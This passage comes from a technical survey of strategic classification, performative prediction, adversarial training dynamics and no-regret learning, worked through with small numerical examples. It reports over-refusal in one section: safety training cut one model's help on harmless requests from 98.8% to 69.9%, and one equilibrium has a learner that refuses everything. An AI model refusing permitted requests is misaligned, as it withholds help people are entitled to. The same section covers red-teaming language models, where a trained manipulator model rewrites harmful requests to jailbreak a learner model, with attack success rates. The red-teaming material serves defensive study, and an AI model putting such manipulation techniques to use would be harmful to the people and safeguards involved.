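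Studying for a test can improve a student's ability as well as their score. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore also let the label depend on the new features, so that someone who raises their score is as likely to be qualified as people who already had that score. They prove that, with a single score, the learner's best cutoff lies between the best cutoff for honest data and the best cutoff for pure manipulation, and can equal either.

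In the score example, anyone who truly reaches 0.5 becomes qualified. With B = 0.2, every cut from 0.5 to 0.7 is an equilibrium with no error, but the learner accepts 70% of applicants at 0.5 and only 50% at 0.7. Suppose instead that the chance of being qualified equals the score. The best cut is then 0.7, with an error of 0.23 compared with 0.27 at 0.5. A learner that cares only about errors and can't tell whether people are improving or faking is safer with the higher cut. Shrivastava and colleagues similarly conclude that the best rule for pure manipulation is a better stand-in than the best rule for honest data.

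### Update speed decides who leads

Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues (2021) argue in *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* that the order of play depends on how often each side updates, so a learner who publishes a rule doesn't necessarily lead. If a spam filter stays in place for months, senders have time to find the best way past it, and the learner leads. If the provider retrains the filter every few hours and senders change their messages once a week, the senders lead, because they have to choose messages that will do well against the retrained filter. Some drivers for a ride-hailing platform led in this way when they agreed to log off together, waited for the pricing algorithm to raise fares in response to the shortage, and logged back on.

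In the model, the slower player updates once per period, and the faster player updates enough times in between to come close to its best response. A slow learner tries a slightly altered decision rule each period and uses the resulting loss to estimate which direction is better. A fast learner only needs to run ordinary gradient descent on the current data. Zrnic and colleagues prove that play approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium with the slower player as leader. In both cases, the applicants must learn well enough to do almost as well, on average, as with the best fixed choice. When the learner leads, its loss must also be convex once it includes the applicants' response.

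Their linear regression example shows that both sides can prefer the applicants to lead. The features have mean zero and variance one and are uncorrelated. The outcome is b·x plus noise, where b can be taken to have length 1. The learner chooses weights θ, and its loss is half the expected squared error. All applicants shift their features by the same vector m, of length at most B, and gain m·θ from the higher prediction. Apart from the noise, the learner loses

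½‖b − θ‖² + ½(m·θ)².

For B = 2, the two orders of play work out as follows:

- If the learner leads, it expects everyone to shift by 2 in the direction of θ. Its best choice is θ = b/5, which gives it a loss of 0.40 and the applicants a gain of 0.40.
- If the applicants lead, they expect a shift of length s along b to make the learner choose θ = b/(1 + s²). Their gain is s/(1 + s²), which is largest at s = 1. They gain 0.50, and the learner loses 0.25.

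The applicants do better by shifting their features less, because a larger shift makes the learner rely less on those features. They can't keep to the smaller shift in a simultaneous game because, whatever θ is, each would gain by shifting further. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore the outcome in which the learner leads.

| B | Learner's loss, Nash or learner leads | Applicants' gain, Nash or learner leads | Learner's loss, applicants lead | Applicants' gain, applicants lead |
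|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Beyond B = 1, a larger budget harms both players at the Nash equilibrium. If the applicants lead, they leave the extra budget unused.

However, the regression example depends on a model without a constant term. Everyone shifts by the same amount, so a learner who could add a constant would subtract the shift and lose nothing, whoever led. The logistic regression example in the same paper is more robust because only applicants with the unfavourable label move, and a constant can't undo that. Zrnic and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off when the applicants lead. Against any fixed rule, the move applicants prefer is also the one that harms the learner most, so a learner who leads faces the worst case. In simulations with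 one feature and B = 2, both sides did clearly better with the applicants leading when 10% or 50% of people had the favourable label. At 90%, or with B = 1, the order made no difference in the long run.

The score example with B = 0.2 gives the opposite result for the learner. If the learner leads, it makes no errors and accepts 50% of applicants. If the applicants could lead as a group, each unqualified person with a score between 0.3 and 0.5 could add 0.2 and display the score of a qualified person who hadn't moved. The learner couldn't tell the two apart, and if slightly fewer than all of these unqualified people did this, its best cut would be 0.5. It would then accept almost 70% of applicants, with an error of nearly 0.2. Each side would want to lead, and Zrnic and colleagues point out that two players who both slow down to become the leader might never interact.

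### Models that change their own data

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues generalized this kind of feedback in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They replace the manipulator's cost function with a map from each model to the data that result when the learner uses it. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. When the data come from people's best responses, a stable model and those responses form a Nash equilibrium. The performatively optimal model has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it produces, so a learner who commits first would choose it. In the score example with B = 0.2, every cut from 0.6 to 0.7 is stable and 0.7 is optimal.

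A condition on responsiveness rules out several stable models. Let κ be the greatest average distance by which the data move when the model changes by one unit. Let γ be the smallest curvature of the loss in the model's parameters, and let β be the greatest rate at which the loss's gradient changes as a data point moves. Compare two models that differ by δ:

1. The data that they produce differ by at most κδ on average.
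2. The average gradients on those data therefore differ by at most βκδ.
3. With curvature of at least γ, the two retrained models differ by at most (κβ/γ)δ.

If κβ/γ is below 1, retraining always brings two different models closer together, so they can't both be stable, because retraining leaves a stable model unchanged. The same contraction ensures that a stable model exists. In the θ and s game, β and γ are both 1, so the condition becomes the familiar κ < 1.

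To see what happens when the condition fails, suppose a website publishes a forecast θ, between 0 and 1, of the chance that a new restaurant will succeed. Diners read the forecast, and the true chance becomes 0.5 + κ(θ − 0.5), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if that value falls outside the range. The learner's loss is its expected squared error, for which β/γ is 1.

| κ | Stable forecasts | Loss at the stable forecasts | Optimal forecasts | Loss at the optimum |
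|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 and 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | every value | 0 to 0.25 | 0 and 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0, 0.5 and 1 | 0, 0.25 and 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 |

At κ = 1 every forecast is self-fulfilling, and at κ = 2 three forecasts are stable. At κ = 0.7 only one forecast is stable, but it has the highest loss of any forecast. A forecast of 1 raises the restaurant's chance to 0.85 and makes the result easier to predict. Retraining doesn't lead to a forecast of 1, because 0.85 fits the data that forecast produces better than 1 does.

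The distance between the stable and optimal models has a simple bound. Call this distance D, and let m be the most that the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit. On the stable model's data, the optimal model has a loss at least γD²/2 higher than the stable one. On its own data, its loss is no higher than the stable model's. The change in the data has to make up the difference, and it can change the loss by at most mκD. Therefore

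D ≤ 2mκ/γ.

For the forecast at κ = 0.7, the bound is 0.7 and the actual distance is 0.5. When people respond weakly, a stable model is always close to an optimal one, although close models may have different losses.

### How much data a stable model needs

A stable model may be hard to find from a sample even if it is unique. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study a learner who outputs a set of possible labels and wants the set to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%, on the data that results from deploying the stable model. They use a responsiveness parameter L, which is an upper bound on how much the probability of any event can change per unit change in the model.

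For L below 1, they prove that the sample needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/(1 − L)², ignoring logarithmic factors. Compared with a population that doesn't respond, the learner needs about 4 times as much data at L = 0.5, 11 times at L = 0.7 and 100 times at L = 0.9. These are worst-case figures for sets of labels, and other learning tasks may need more or less. One of their algorithms matches this rate but requires a condition of the same form as κβ/γ < 1. Another needs only L < 1, but the sample size in its guarantee grows as 1/(1 − L)³, which is about 37 times as much data at L = 0.7.

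At L = 1 or above, no amount of data can guarantee both the desired coverage and a set that ever leaves out a label. The proof compares two populations:

1. When the learner predicts θ, the label is 1 with probability θ + e in the first population and θ − e in the second. These probabilities can't go above 1 − e or below e.
2. At any prediction, the two populations differ by at most 2e, so a small e makes them almost impossible to tell apart from a given sample.
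3. The stable prediction is 1 − e in the first population and e in the second. A set that leaves out one of the labels is nearly always right in one population and nearly always wrong in the other.

The result concerns a guarantee for all populations with such an L, so a learner may still succeed with a particular population. L depends partly on manipulation costs. In one example, applicants face a quadratic cost, and halving it doubles the distance they move in response to any rule.

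### When a smaller model class helps

A learner who can't commit to one model may be able to commit to a smaller set of models, and Handina and Mazumdar's theorem on restricting one's own action set applies to this case. The theorem requires a strongly monotone pseudo-gradient, and both losses must be jointly convex in the two players' choices and have gradients that don't change too fast. The equilibrium must lie inside the learner's set, and the manipulator's best response must change as the learner moves away from the equilibrium. Some other pair of choices must also help the learner without harming the manipulator, which means that the equilibrium isn't Pareto optimal in the paper's sense.

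A small game illustrates the result. The learner chooses a weight θ for a feature that predicts best at θ = 1, and applicants inflate the feature by e. The costs are

learner: ½(θ − 1)² + ½e²

applicants: ½(e − θ/2)²

At the Nash equilibrium, the learner sets the weight θ to 1, applicants inflate the feature by e = 0.5, and the learner's loss is 0.125. If the learner rules out weights above 0.8, it chooses 0.8, applicants inflate the feature by only 0.4, and the loss falls to 0.10. The cap has to be permanent because, once e is 0.4, the learner could reduce its loss to 0.08 by returning to θ = 1, and applicants who expected this would go back to e = 0.5.

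The general proof follows the same steps:

1. At the equilibrium, a small change in the learner's model has no direct effect on its loss, because the model is already a best response.
2. The change also moves the manipulator's choice. Since the equilibrium isn't Pareto optimal, the learner's loss is sensitive to that choice.
3. The learner can therefore find a nearby model θ′ that lowers its loss once the manipulator has responded.
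4. It removes every model that it would prefer to θ′ against that response. The simplest way is to keep only θ′.

Step 3 has a gap if the manipulator chooses two or more numbers. The learner's model may influence only the first number, while the learner's loss depends only on the second. For example, let the learner's loss be ½θ² + ½(e₂ − 1)² and the manipulator's be ½(e₁ − θ)² + ½e₂² + θ. This game meets all the stated conditions, and its equilibrium isn't Pareto optimal. But the manipulator always sets e₂ to zero, so the learner's loss is at least ½ whichever models it removes. The theorem holds when the manipulator chooses a single number. Otherwise it needs the further condition that the learner can influence something that affects its loss.

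In Handina and Mazumdar's strategic classification example, a share α of the population objects to the use of certain protected features. This group reports its data honestly if the learner's decisions never differ from those it would make without these features, and otherwise replaces its data with random noise. Handina and Mazumdar prove that a learner that can't use the protected features does better than one that can, once α is at least n times the restricted learner's error on honest data, where n is the number of labels.

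For two labels, suppose that the error on honest data is 4% with all features and 10% without the protected ones. If a fifth of the population objects, the learner's error with all features is 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 50%, or 13.2%, so it does better without the protected features. The break-even share is about 13%, which is below the 20% that the general result requires. The conclusion depends on the group being willing to spoil its own data, which the example assumes.

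Handina and Mazumdar find that a larger model class never raises the loss of a learner who moves first, because the learner can still publish any model in the smaller class. At a Nash equilibrium, restricting the class helps because it replaces part of the commitment that the learner lacks.

### When faking can be detected

So far the learner has had to answer manipulation with the rule itself. Lenders also check incomes, and tax authorities audit returns. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, let the learner commit to a linear rule and to a chance of detection for each feature that people can fake. If costs are linear, applicants stop faking a feature when

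chance of detection × loss from being caught ≥ saving from faking.

An applicant who is caught faking loses the difference in value between being accepted and being caught. Faking saves the applicant the cost of the best honest alternative minus the cost of faking. If improving honestly would cost more than acceptance is worth, the saving is the value of acceptance minus the cost of faking.

In one example, an applicant needs one more point to be accepted. Earning a credential costs 0.6, faking income costs 0.3 and faking assets costs 0.2. Acceptance is worth 1 and being caught is worth −1, so the loss from being caught is 2. With a 5% chance of detection, the expected penalty adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, and the applicant fakes assets at a total cost of 0.3. With a 40% chance, faking income costs 1.1 and faking assets costs 1.0, so the applicant earns the credential. Before the penalty,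 faking assets costs 0.4 less than earning the credential, so a 20% chance of detection would have been enough to remove that advantage.

Audits also reduce the budget in the score example. Let acceptance be worth 1 and let each 0.1 of faked score reduce the applicant's payoff by 0.5, which gives B = 0.2. As before, let the loss from being caught be 2. A 25% chance of detection reduces the largest worthwhile fake to 0.1, and the equilibrium cuts then run from 0.55 to 0.60. The cut at 0.60 no longer has zero error, because everyone who fakes there is qualified and the learner rejects the quarter it catches, or 2.5% of all applicants. With a 50% chance of detection, nobody fakes, and the learner can use the honest cut of 0.5 without error.

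Applicants respond only to the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty, so rare checks with a severe penalty can deter them as well as frequent checks with a mild one. The two policies have different effects on honest applicants whom an audit wrongly flags. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti find that a firm that doesn't bear the harm to these applicants prefers severe penalties and few checks, while a planner who counts it prefers the reverse. Total welfare is highest when the firm audits just enough to deter faking, because further audits lead to more false accusations.

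## Retraining in turns and the failure to settle

A game can have an equilibrium that its players never reach. An obvious way to look for one is to take turns. The manipulator alters the data to do the most damage to the current model, the learner retrains on the altered data, and they repeat. Adversarial training is a version of this procedure. In the θ and s game, taking turns reaches the equilibrium whenever κ is between 0 and 1, much as repeated retraining on a responsive population does. In other games, the procedure can cycle forever.

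In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) show this for a linear classifier. The label y is +1 or −1, feature i has mean μᵢy, and the features are independent of one another once the label is known. The learner chooses weights w and predicts the sign of w·x. The manipulator can shift each feature of each input by up to ε, which turns x into x′. It gains whatever the learner loses, which is

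average of max(0, 1 − y(w·x′)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first term is the hinge loss, and the second penalises large weights. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, because the manipulator can then make the two class means meet or swap sides.

### One feature that keeps changing its meaning

Suppose there is a single feature that always equals 0.3y, with ε = 0.5 and λ = 1. For these numbers, the learner's best weight is simply the altered value of the feature in positive inputs. Taking turns then goes as follows:

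1. On unaltered data, positive inputs are at 0.3, so the learner sets w = 0.3.
2. The manipulator shifts each class by 0.5 towards the other. Positive inputs are now at −0.2 and negative ones at 0.2, so the learner reverses its weight to −0.2.
3. Against a negative weight, the manipulator does most damage by shifting the other way. Positive inputs move to 0.8, and the learner sets w = 0.8.
4. The manipulator moves positive inputs back to −0.2, and steps 2 and 3 repeat.

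Both models in this cycle get every input wrong once the manipulator has responded to them.

At equilibrium, the manipulator shifts each class by exactly 0.3, so that both sit at zero. The feature then carries no information, and the learner gives it no weight. Every shift now does the same damage, so shifting by 0.3 is only one of many best responses, and a manipulator that takes turns has no reason to choose it. If the manipulator leaves the data alone when it can't gain, the learner goes back to w = 0.3 and the cycle starts again. Taking turns can therefore move the players away from the equilibrium even if the learner starts with the right classifier.

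With ε = 0.2, the manipulator can only push positive inputs down to 0.1. The learner lowers its weight to 0.1, the same shift is still the best attack, and neither side changes again. Whenever the budget ε is below μ, retraining in turns reaches the equilibrium weight of μ − ε. When ε is above μ, the equilibrium weight is zero, but retraining in turns alternates between μ − ε and μ + ε.

| ε | Weights when players take turns | Weight at equilibrium | Value of the game | Highest worst-case loss among those weights |
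|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.980 | 0.980 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.4 | −0.1 and 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1.315 |
| 0.5 | −0.2 and 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 1.480 |

Past the critical budget, increasing the radius doesn't change the equilibrium weight or the value, but it widens the swings and makes the learner's worst model worse.

### The proof for many features

Balcan and colleagues construct an equilibrium for any number of features in the same way. The manipulator shifts each robust feature by the full ε towards the other class and cancels the mean of each non-robust feature. They prove that every equilibrium gives non-robust features zero weight and that all equilibria have the same classifier. The manipulator's strategy may differ between equilibria, because some inputs lie so far on the correct side of the boundary that no permitted shift causes any loss.

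This equilibrium depends on the manipulator being willing to move inputs for no gain. In the one-feature example, any penalty for moving them would eliminate the equilibrium, as in Pinot and colleagues' game. The equilibrium also depends on the classifier being linear, because a more flexible classifier might distinguish two classes that have the same mean but differently shaped distributions.

For the failure to converge, the proof uses data with one robust feature, which equals the label with probability p and its opposite otherwise, and d non-robust features that are each weakly informative:

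1. If a non-robust feature has a positive weight, the manipulator moves its mean to zero or past it, so the next weight is zero or negative. The reverse holds for a negative weight.
2. Each of these weights therefore changes by at least its own size in every round.
3. If d and λ are large enough, the learner always puts at least a fixed share of its squared weight on non-robust features.
4. If the weights converged, the changes would shrink to zero, and by steps 2 and 3 so would the whole weight vector. But the learner's best response always has at least a certain positive length, so the weights can't converge.

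The conditions on d and λ are there only to ensure the learner keeps using the non-robust features. The one-feature example cycles without these conditions.

### What happened in the experiments

The worst attack on a linear classifier lowers every margin by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A learner can therefore minimise the worst-case loss directly instead of retraining in turns. Balcan and colleagues prove that this method also gives non-robust features no weight. The learner is in effect moving first, which is no disadvantage in a zero-sum game that has an equilibrium.

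The experiment compared the two methods on artificial data with about 2,000 features. The robust feature was right 70% of the time. Each of the others had a mean of 0.01y and a standard deviation of 0.01, and ε was 0.02. Taking turns produced a classifier that was 100% accurate on unaltered data and 0% accurate under attack. Direct minimisation gave 70% on both, the accuracy of the robust feature alone. The theorem requires λ above about 2 for these data, but the experiment used λ = 0.01, so the failure also occurs outside the cases the proof covers.

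The other test was to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, with ε at 64 on a scale of 255. After ten rounds, accuracy under attack was about 80% with direct minimisation and 20% with turn-taking. At ε = 96 the figures were about 50% and 0%, and at ε = 128 both were 0%. The theorem doesn't apply because neighbouring pixels aren't independent, but the weights kept fluctuating in the same way.

In these runs the learner took five gradient steps between attacks. When it took only one, the two methods did about equally well, and with two steps the accuracy of turn-taking fell by 10 points. This is probably because a learner that takes one small step against a new attack follows the slope of its worst-case loss. That loss is convex for a linear classifier, so small steps lead towards its minimum. A learner that trains fully on each attack jumps to the best response to an attack that is about to change.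 Much practical adversarial training is closer to the single step, so these results are evidence against thorough retraining in turns rather than against turn-taking in general.

### Averaging over past rounds

In a zero-sum game, players can reach an equilibrium by averaging. As in Steinhardt and colleagues' bound on poisoning, the theory uses each player's average regret against the best fixed choice. Suppose the loss L is convex in the learner's choice and concave in the manipulator's. Let x̄ and ȳ be the averages of their choices over all rounds, ℓ the average loss, and r_L and r_M their regrets. Then

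max over y of L(x̄, y) ≤ ℓ + r_M

min over x of L(x, ȳ) ≥ ℓ − r_L.

The first line holds because, by convexity, the averaged model does at least as well against any y as the past models did on average. The second line holds for the same reason with the roles reversed. So neither player can gain more than r_L + r_M by moving away from the averages. If both players' regret shrinks to zero, the averages approach equilibrium.

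Averaging doesn't help players who respond only to the last round, because their regret need not shrink. In the cycle between −0.2 and 0.8, the average weight is 0.3, which is the weight for honest data, and the manipulator can defeat it completely.

If the learner instead trains on all the altered data so far, it converges to the equilibrium. In the one-feature example, its weight is then 0.3 minus the average past shift, where a positive shift moves each class towards the other. When the average is below 0.3, the weight is positive, and the manipulator responds with a shift of 0.5, which raises the average. When the average is above 0.3, the manipulator shifts by −0.5 and lowers it. Each new shift makes up a smaller share of the average, so the average approaches 0.3 and the weight approaches zero. The first few weights are −0.2, 0.3, 0.13 and 0.05.

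The players' average choices can converge while their individual choices keep changing. Balcan and colleagues cite earlier work in which both players used a standard low-regret procedure and their actions cycled. Averages are hard to use with neural networks because averaging two networks' weights isn't the same as averaging their predictions, and keeping every past network takes a lot of memory.

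### Looking one step ahead

In the simple game L = xy, the learner picks x to lower the product and the manipulator picks y to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size η at the same time, each round multiplies their squared distance from this point by 1 + η², so they spiral outwards. Other procedures make the players' current choices converge.

The extragradient method is the trial-step procedure that Brückner and colleagues used for one of their spam-filter algorithms. With F as the pseudo-gradient, a round starting at z is

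z̃ = z − ηF(z), z′ = z − ηF(z̃).

If F is monotone, then F(z̃)·(z̃ − z\*) ≥ 0 for any equilibrium z\*, so a step along −F(z̃) doesn't lead away from it. Suppose also that F changes by at most K times the distance between two points, and that no limits on the players' choices bind. Expanding the square then gives

‖z′ − z\*‖² ≤ ‖z − z\*‖² − η²(1 − η²K²)‖F(z)‖².

With extragradient steps, the distance to equilibrium falls in every round if ηK is below 1, unless the players are already at an equilibrium. For L = xy and η = 0.5, plain steps multiply the squared distance by 1.25, while extragradient steps multiply it by about 0.81. Optimistic methods get a similar effect with one gradient calculation per round by using the previous round's gradient to predict the next.

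In the one-feature game, the penalty on w damps the spiral, so even plain gradient steps settle if they are small. Full best responses fail to settle because the manipulator jumps between shifts of 0.5 and −0.5, skipping the 0.3 needed for equilibrium.

### When a player departs from the procedure

All these guarantees assume that both players follow the procedure, but a real manipulator may not. Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, examine how much departure from the procedure optimistic methods can tolerate. They study games with finitely many actions and mixed strategies in which some positively weighted sum of the players' regrets can never be negative. Two-player zero-sum games meet this condition, as do harmonic games, a class of general-sum games in which the players' interests conflict.

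When every player follows the procedure, at some point within the first few multiples of 1/δ² rounds their strategies form an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than about δ by switching. The strategies also approach the set of equilibria, and they converge to a single equilibrium if the equilibria are separated by some minimum distance.

In a two-player zero-sum game, that last condition is equivalent to having a single equilibrium, because a mixture of two equilibria is also an equilibrium. When the manipulator can corrupt two of the four copies, the attribute game has a continuous range of equilibria. The theorem shows that play in this game approaches that range, but not that it settles at any point within it.

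Zhou and colleagues then let each player depart from the prescribed probabilities and add up the departures over all rounds. If the total is finite, the same convergence results hold, and the number of rounds needed still grows as 1/δ², with extra terms that depend on the total. The total is finite if, for example, a manipulator ignores the procedure for 100 rounds and then returns to it, or departs by an amount that shrinks as 1/t² in round t. Departing by one percentage point in every round violates the condition, because the total grows without limit. The result therefore covers mistakes and temporary interference, but not a manipulator who permanently prefers another strategy.

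### Language models trained against each other

Several groups now train language models in this kind of game. One model, the manipulator, rewrites requests to mislead another, the learner. The learner should decline harmful requests and help with harmless ones. A third model judges the answers, and reinforcement learning uses its judgements to make rewarded behaviour more likely in both players.

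Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, use one network for both roles and base their method on a zero-sum game. They prove that at a Nash equilibrium the learner's reward is at least zero on every request, which in their scoring means that the answer is safe. They assume that a refusal always earns exactly zero, and the result then takes three steps:

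1. A learner who refused everything would get zero whatever the manipulator sent, so its reward at equilibrium is at least zero.
2. At equilibrium, the manipulator sends the requests on which the learner does worst.
3. The learner's reward is therefore at least zero on every other request too.

The theorem starts from an equilibrium and doesn't show that training reaches one. If the learner's answers are partly random, the argument limits only the average reward, so good answers could offset an occasional harmful one. The theorem also allows a useless learner. If no answer to some request beats a refusal, then it is an equilibrium for the learner to refuse everything and the manipulator to always send that request. To avoid this, Liu and colleagues mix in harmless requests and penalise the learner for refusing them. They also reward the manipulator for preserving a request's original intent,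 so the game they train isn't exactly zero-sum.

The experiments covered five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model's rate of harmful answers to a set of deliberately misleading requests fell from 74% to 37%, compared with 51% after similar training against a fixed set of attacks. The model still helped with 97% of the harmless requests in the same collection, down from 99%. During training, the manipulator's success rate declined as the learner improved.

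A declining success rate is consistent with convergence, but it could also mean that the learner has adapted to one particular opponent. A direct test would be to freeze the learner and train a new manipulator against it until the manipulator stopped improving. Liu and colleagues tried three outside attack programs that adapt to the model. One of these programs, which works over several turns of conversation, still succeeded 66% of the time against the largest model, down from 76%. Their game has a single turn, so this result doesn't rule out an equilibrium within it. They acknowledge that reaching an exact equilibrium is challenging in practice.

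*Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also gives the two roles opposite rewards and credits this with stabilising the training. Opposite rewards can't both rise together, but they don't guarantee that play settles, since the one-feature game is zero-sum and still cycles.

### A game that isn't zero-sum

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that giving the players opposite rewards makes the manipulator's task too easy. The manipulator can win by getting the learner to produce gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a safe redirection. They therefore reward the manipulator only when the learner helps with a harmful request or redirects a harmless one. They also use separate networks for the two players and penalize each for drifting from its starting model.

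They claim that this game has a unique Nash equilibrium. Their argument treats a strategy as a table with a separate probability for every possible answer to every request. The penalty makes each player's objective strongly concave in its own table. The learner's best answer to a request, they say, doesn't depend on how often the manipulator sends it. The learner's best table is therefore fixed, and the manipulator has a single best response to it. If this is right, the players can't cycle.

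The claim fails if the same wording can come from both a harmful and a harmless request. The learner sees only the wording, so its best answer depends on which kind the manipulator sends more often. If the learner helps, the manipulator can use that wording for harmful requests, and if the learner then redirects, the manipulator can switch to harmless ones. This is the same reversal as in the one-feature example, though a strong enough penalty for drifting might damp it. A real network also differs from a table because changing its answer to one request changes its answers to others.

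The next table gives results from Paulus and colleagues for a model with 7 billion parameters, on two public test sets. Each figure is the share of misleading harmful requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Training | HarmBench | WildJailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 31.6% | 69.6% |
| Liu and colleagues' method | 16.8% | 41.1% |
| New game, judge gives scores | 14.9% | 22.3% |
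| New game, judge compares pairs of answers | 4.7% | 8.5% |
| The same, with the manipulator not trained to mislead | 5.1% | 16.6% |
| The same, with a trained manipulator but no averaging | 19.9% | 49.5% |

In the version with the best results, the requests and answers used for training come from running averages of the two networks' weights. Removing the averages worsens the results far more than leaving the manipulator untrained. This fits the theory of averaging, although no theorem covers averages of network weights. The version with scores already includes the change of game and the separate networks, so these two changes account for only part of the improvement over Liu and colleagues' method.

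The learner's general abilities hardly changed, but becoming safer sometimes made it less helpful. A second model, with 8 billion parameters, went from helping with 98.8% of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak to helping with 69.9%.

Paulus and colleagues report steady learning curves for the versions that compare pairs of answers and unstable ones for the version that uses scores. They limited every run to 48 hours or 1,000 steps, so a run could end while one player could still improve. Their closest evidence on equilibrium is a test of the finished 7-billion-parameter learner against several manipulators. With ten attempts per request, the manipulator from its own training succeeded on 11.3% of requests. Two outside programs that write readable text succeeded on 7.2% and 10.0%, so neither did better, as one would expect near an equilibrium. But these programs had not trained against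 this learner, and a third, which writes unreadable text that the game deliberately excludes, succeeded on 25.3%.

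## Repeated play, where the learning algorithm is the strategy

In a repeated game, the learner's strategy is its learning algorithm, the rule it chooses for turning past data into the next model. The manipulator's moves are the data the algorithm learns from, so a manipulator who knows the algorithm can plan several rounds ahead and steer the models it produces. The players who cycled when they retrained in turns did not plan ahead, because each responded only to the other's last move.

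### Regret and swap regret

Suppose the game lasts T rounds, the learner plays action bₜ in round t, and action b would have earned it uₜ(b). Two measures of how well it did are

regret = max over b of Σ [uₜ(b) − uₜ(bₜ)]

swap regret = max over π of Σ [uₜ(π(bₜ)) − uₜ(bₜ)]

The first is the regret used earlier, summed over the rounds instead of averaged. Swap regret uses a finer correction, a rule π that replaces each action with another every time the learner played it, such as "every time I played Right, I should have played Mid". An algorithm is no-regret if its regret grows more slowly than T whatever the manipulator does, and no-swap-regret if the same is true of its swap regret.

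Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, compare the manipulator's earnings with its Stackelberg value, the most it can earn per round by committing to one mixed strategy. Against any no-regret learner, it can get arbitrarily close to this value. It plays its committed strategy in every round, tilted slightly so that the response it wants is the learner's only best one. A no-regret learner can play anything else in only a vanishing share of rounds. (The proof assumes that no action of the learner's is always matched or beaten by a mixture of its others.)

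Some no-regret algorithms let the manipulator earn more than this. Deng and colleagues call an algorithm mean-based if it nearly always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. Several standard methods, including multiplicative weights, are mean-based.

### A two-phase attack

The table is a version of their example with round numbers. Each cell gives the manipulator's payoff, then the learner's.

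| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The manipulator wants to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. If it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner prefers Mid, and the manipulator loses 2 per round. If it commits to Bottom half the time or less, no response by the learner gives the manipulator a positive average payoff. Its Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

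The game now lasts 1,000 rounds, and the learner always plays the action with the highest total payoff so far. The manipulator plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner's next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right |
| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | – |

Mid does so badly in the first phase that the learner avoids it until the end, although it is the best response throughout the second phase. The manipulator earns 2 in each of the last 450 rounds, an average of 0.9 per round over the whole game. In the original example, the learner's payoff for Left against Top shrinks as the game gets longer, and the manipulator's average approaches 1.

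The learner's regret is zero because it earned nothing in total, and no single action played in every round would have earned more. But its swap regret is 450, because playing Mid would have earned 1 in each of the rounds where it played Right.

### Why low swap regret stops the attack

We can see why a no-swap-regret learner is safe by grouping the rounds by the learner's action. The manipulator's average play in the rounds where the learner chose Right is a mixed strategy. If Right weren't close to a best response to that strategy, the learner could have gained a lot by swapping Right for a better action, so its swap regret would be high. The same holds for every other action. In each group, the manipulator therefore earns about what it would by committing to some mixed strategy, which is at most its Stackelberg value.

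Low ordinary regret is enough in two cases. If the learner has only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, because the gain from swapping both actions is the sum of the gains from replacing each one with the other. If the game is zero-sum, a no-regret learner already limits the manipulator to the value of the game, so the learner doesn't need low swap regret against a manipulator who only wants to do damage.

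These results also give an approximate Nash equilibrium in algorithms, in which the learner uses a no-swap-regret algorithm and the manipulator plays its slightly tilted Stackelberg strategy in every round. The manipulator can't gain much by changing its plan, because the learner's algorithm limits its payoff. The learner can't gain much by changing its algorithm, because it already does nearly as well as the best fixed response, and no algorithm can do better than that against a fixed mixed strategy. The manipulator is the leader even though neither player announced a strategy, much like the applicants who led because they updated less often than the learner.

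### Spending limits and phases

Bidders in online advertising have a fixed sum to spend over many auctions. This limit caps what a player can spend over the whole game, whereas the budgets in earlier sections cap how much of the learner's data the manipulator produces.

*Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (Fikioris, Sivan and Tardos, 2026) shows that a manipulator with a spending limit may do better by splitting the game into phases, even if the learner responds perfectly in each one. In the paper's example, both players choose A or B. Each gets 3 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. The manipulator pays 3 whenever both choose A, and may pay at most 0.5 per round on average.

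With a single mixed strategy, the learner chooses A only if the manipulator plays A at least a quarter of the time. Doing so would use 0.75 per round, which is over the limit, so the manipulator does best by always playing B and earning 1. With two phases, the manipulator plays A for a sixth of the game and B for the rest. This uses exactly 0.5 per round and earns 3/6 + 5/6 = 4/3.

| Spending limit per round | Best payoff, one phase | Best payoff, two phases |
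|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |

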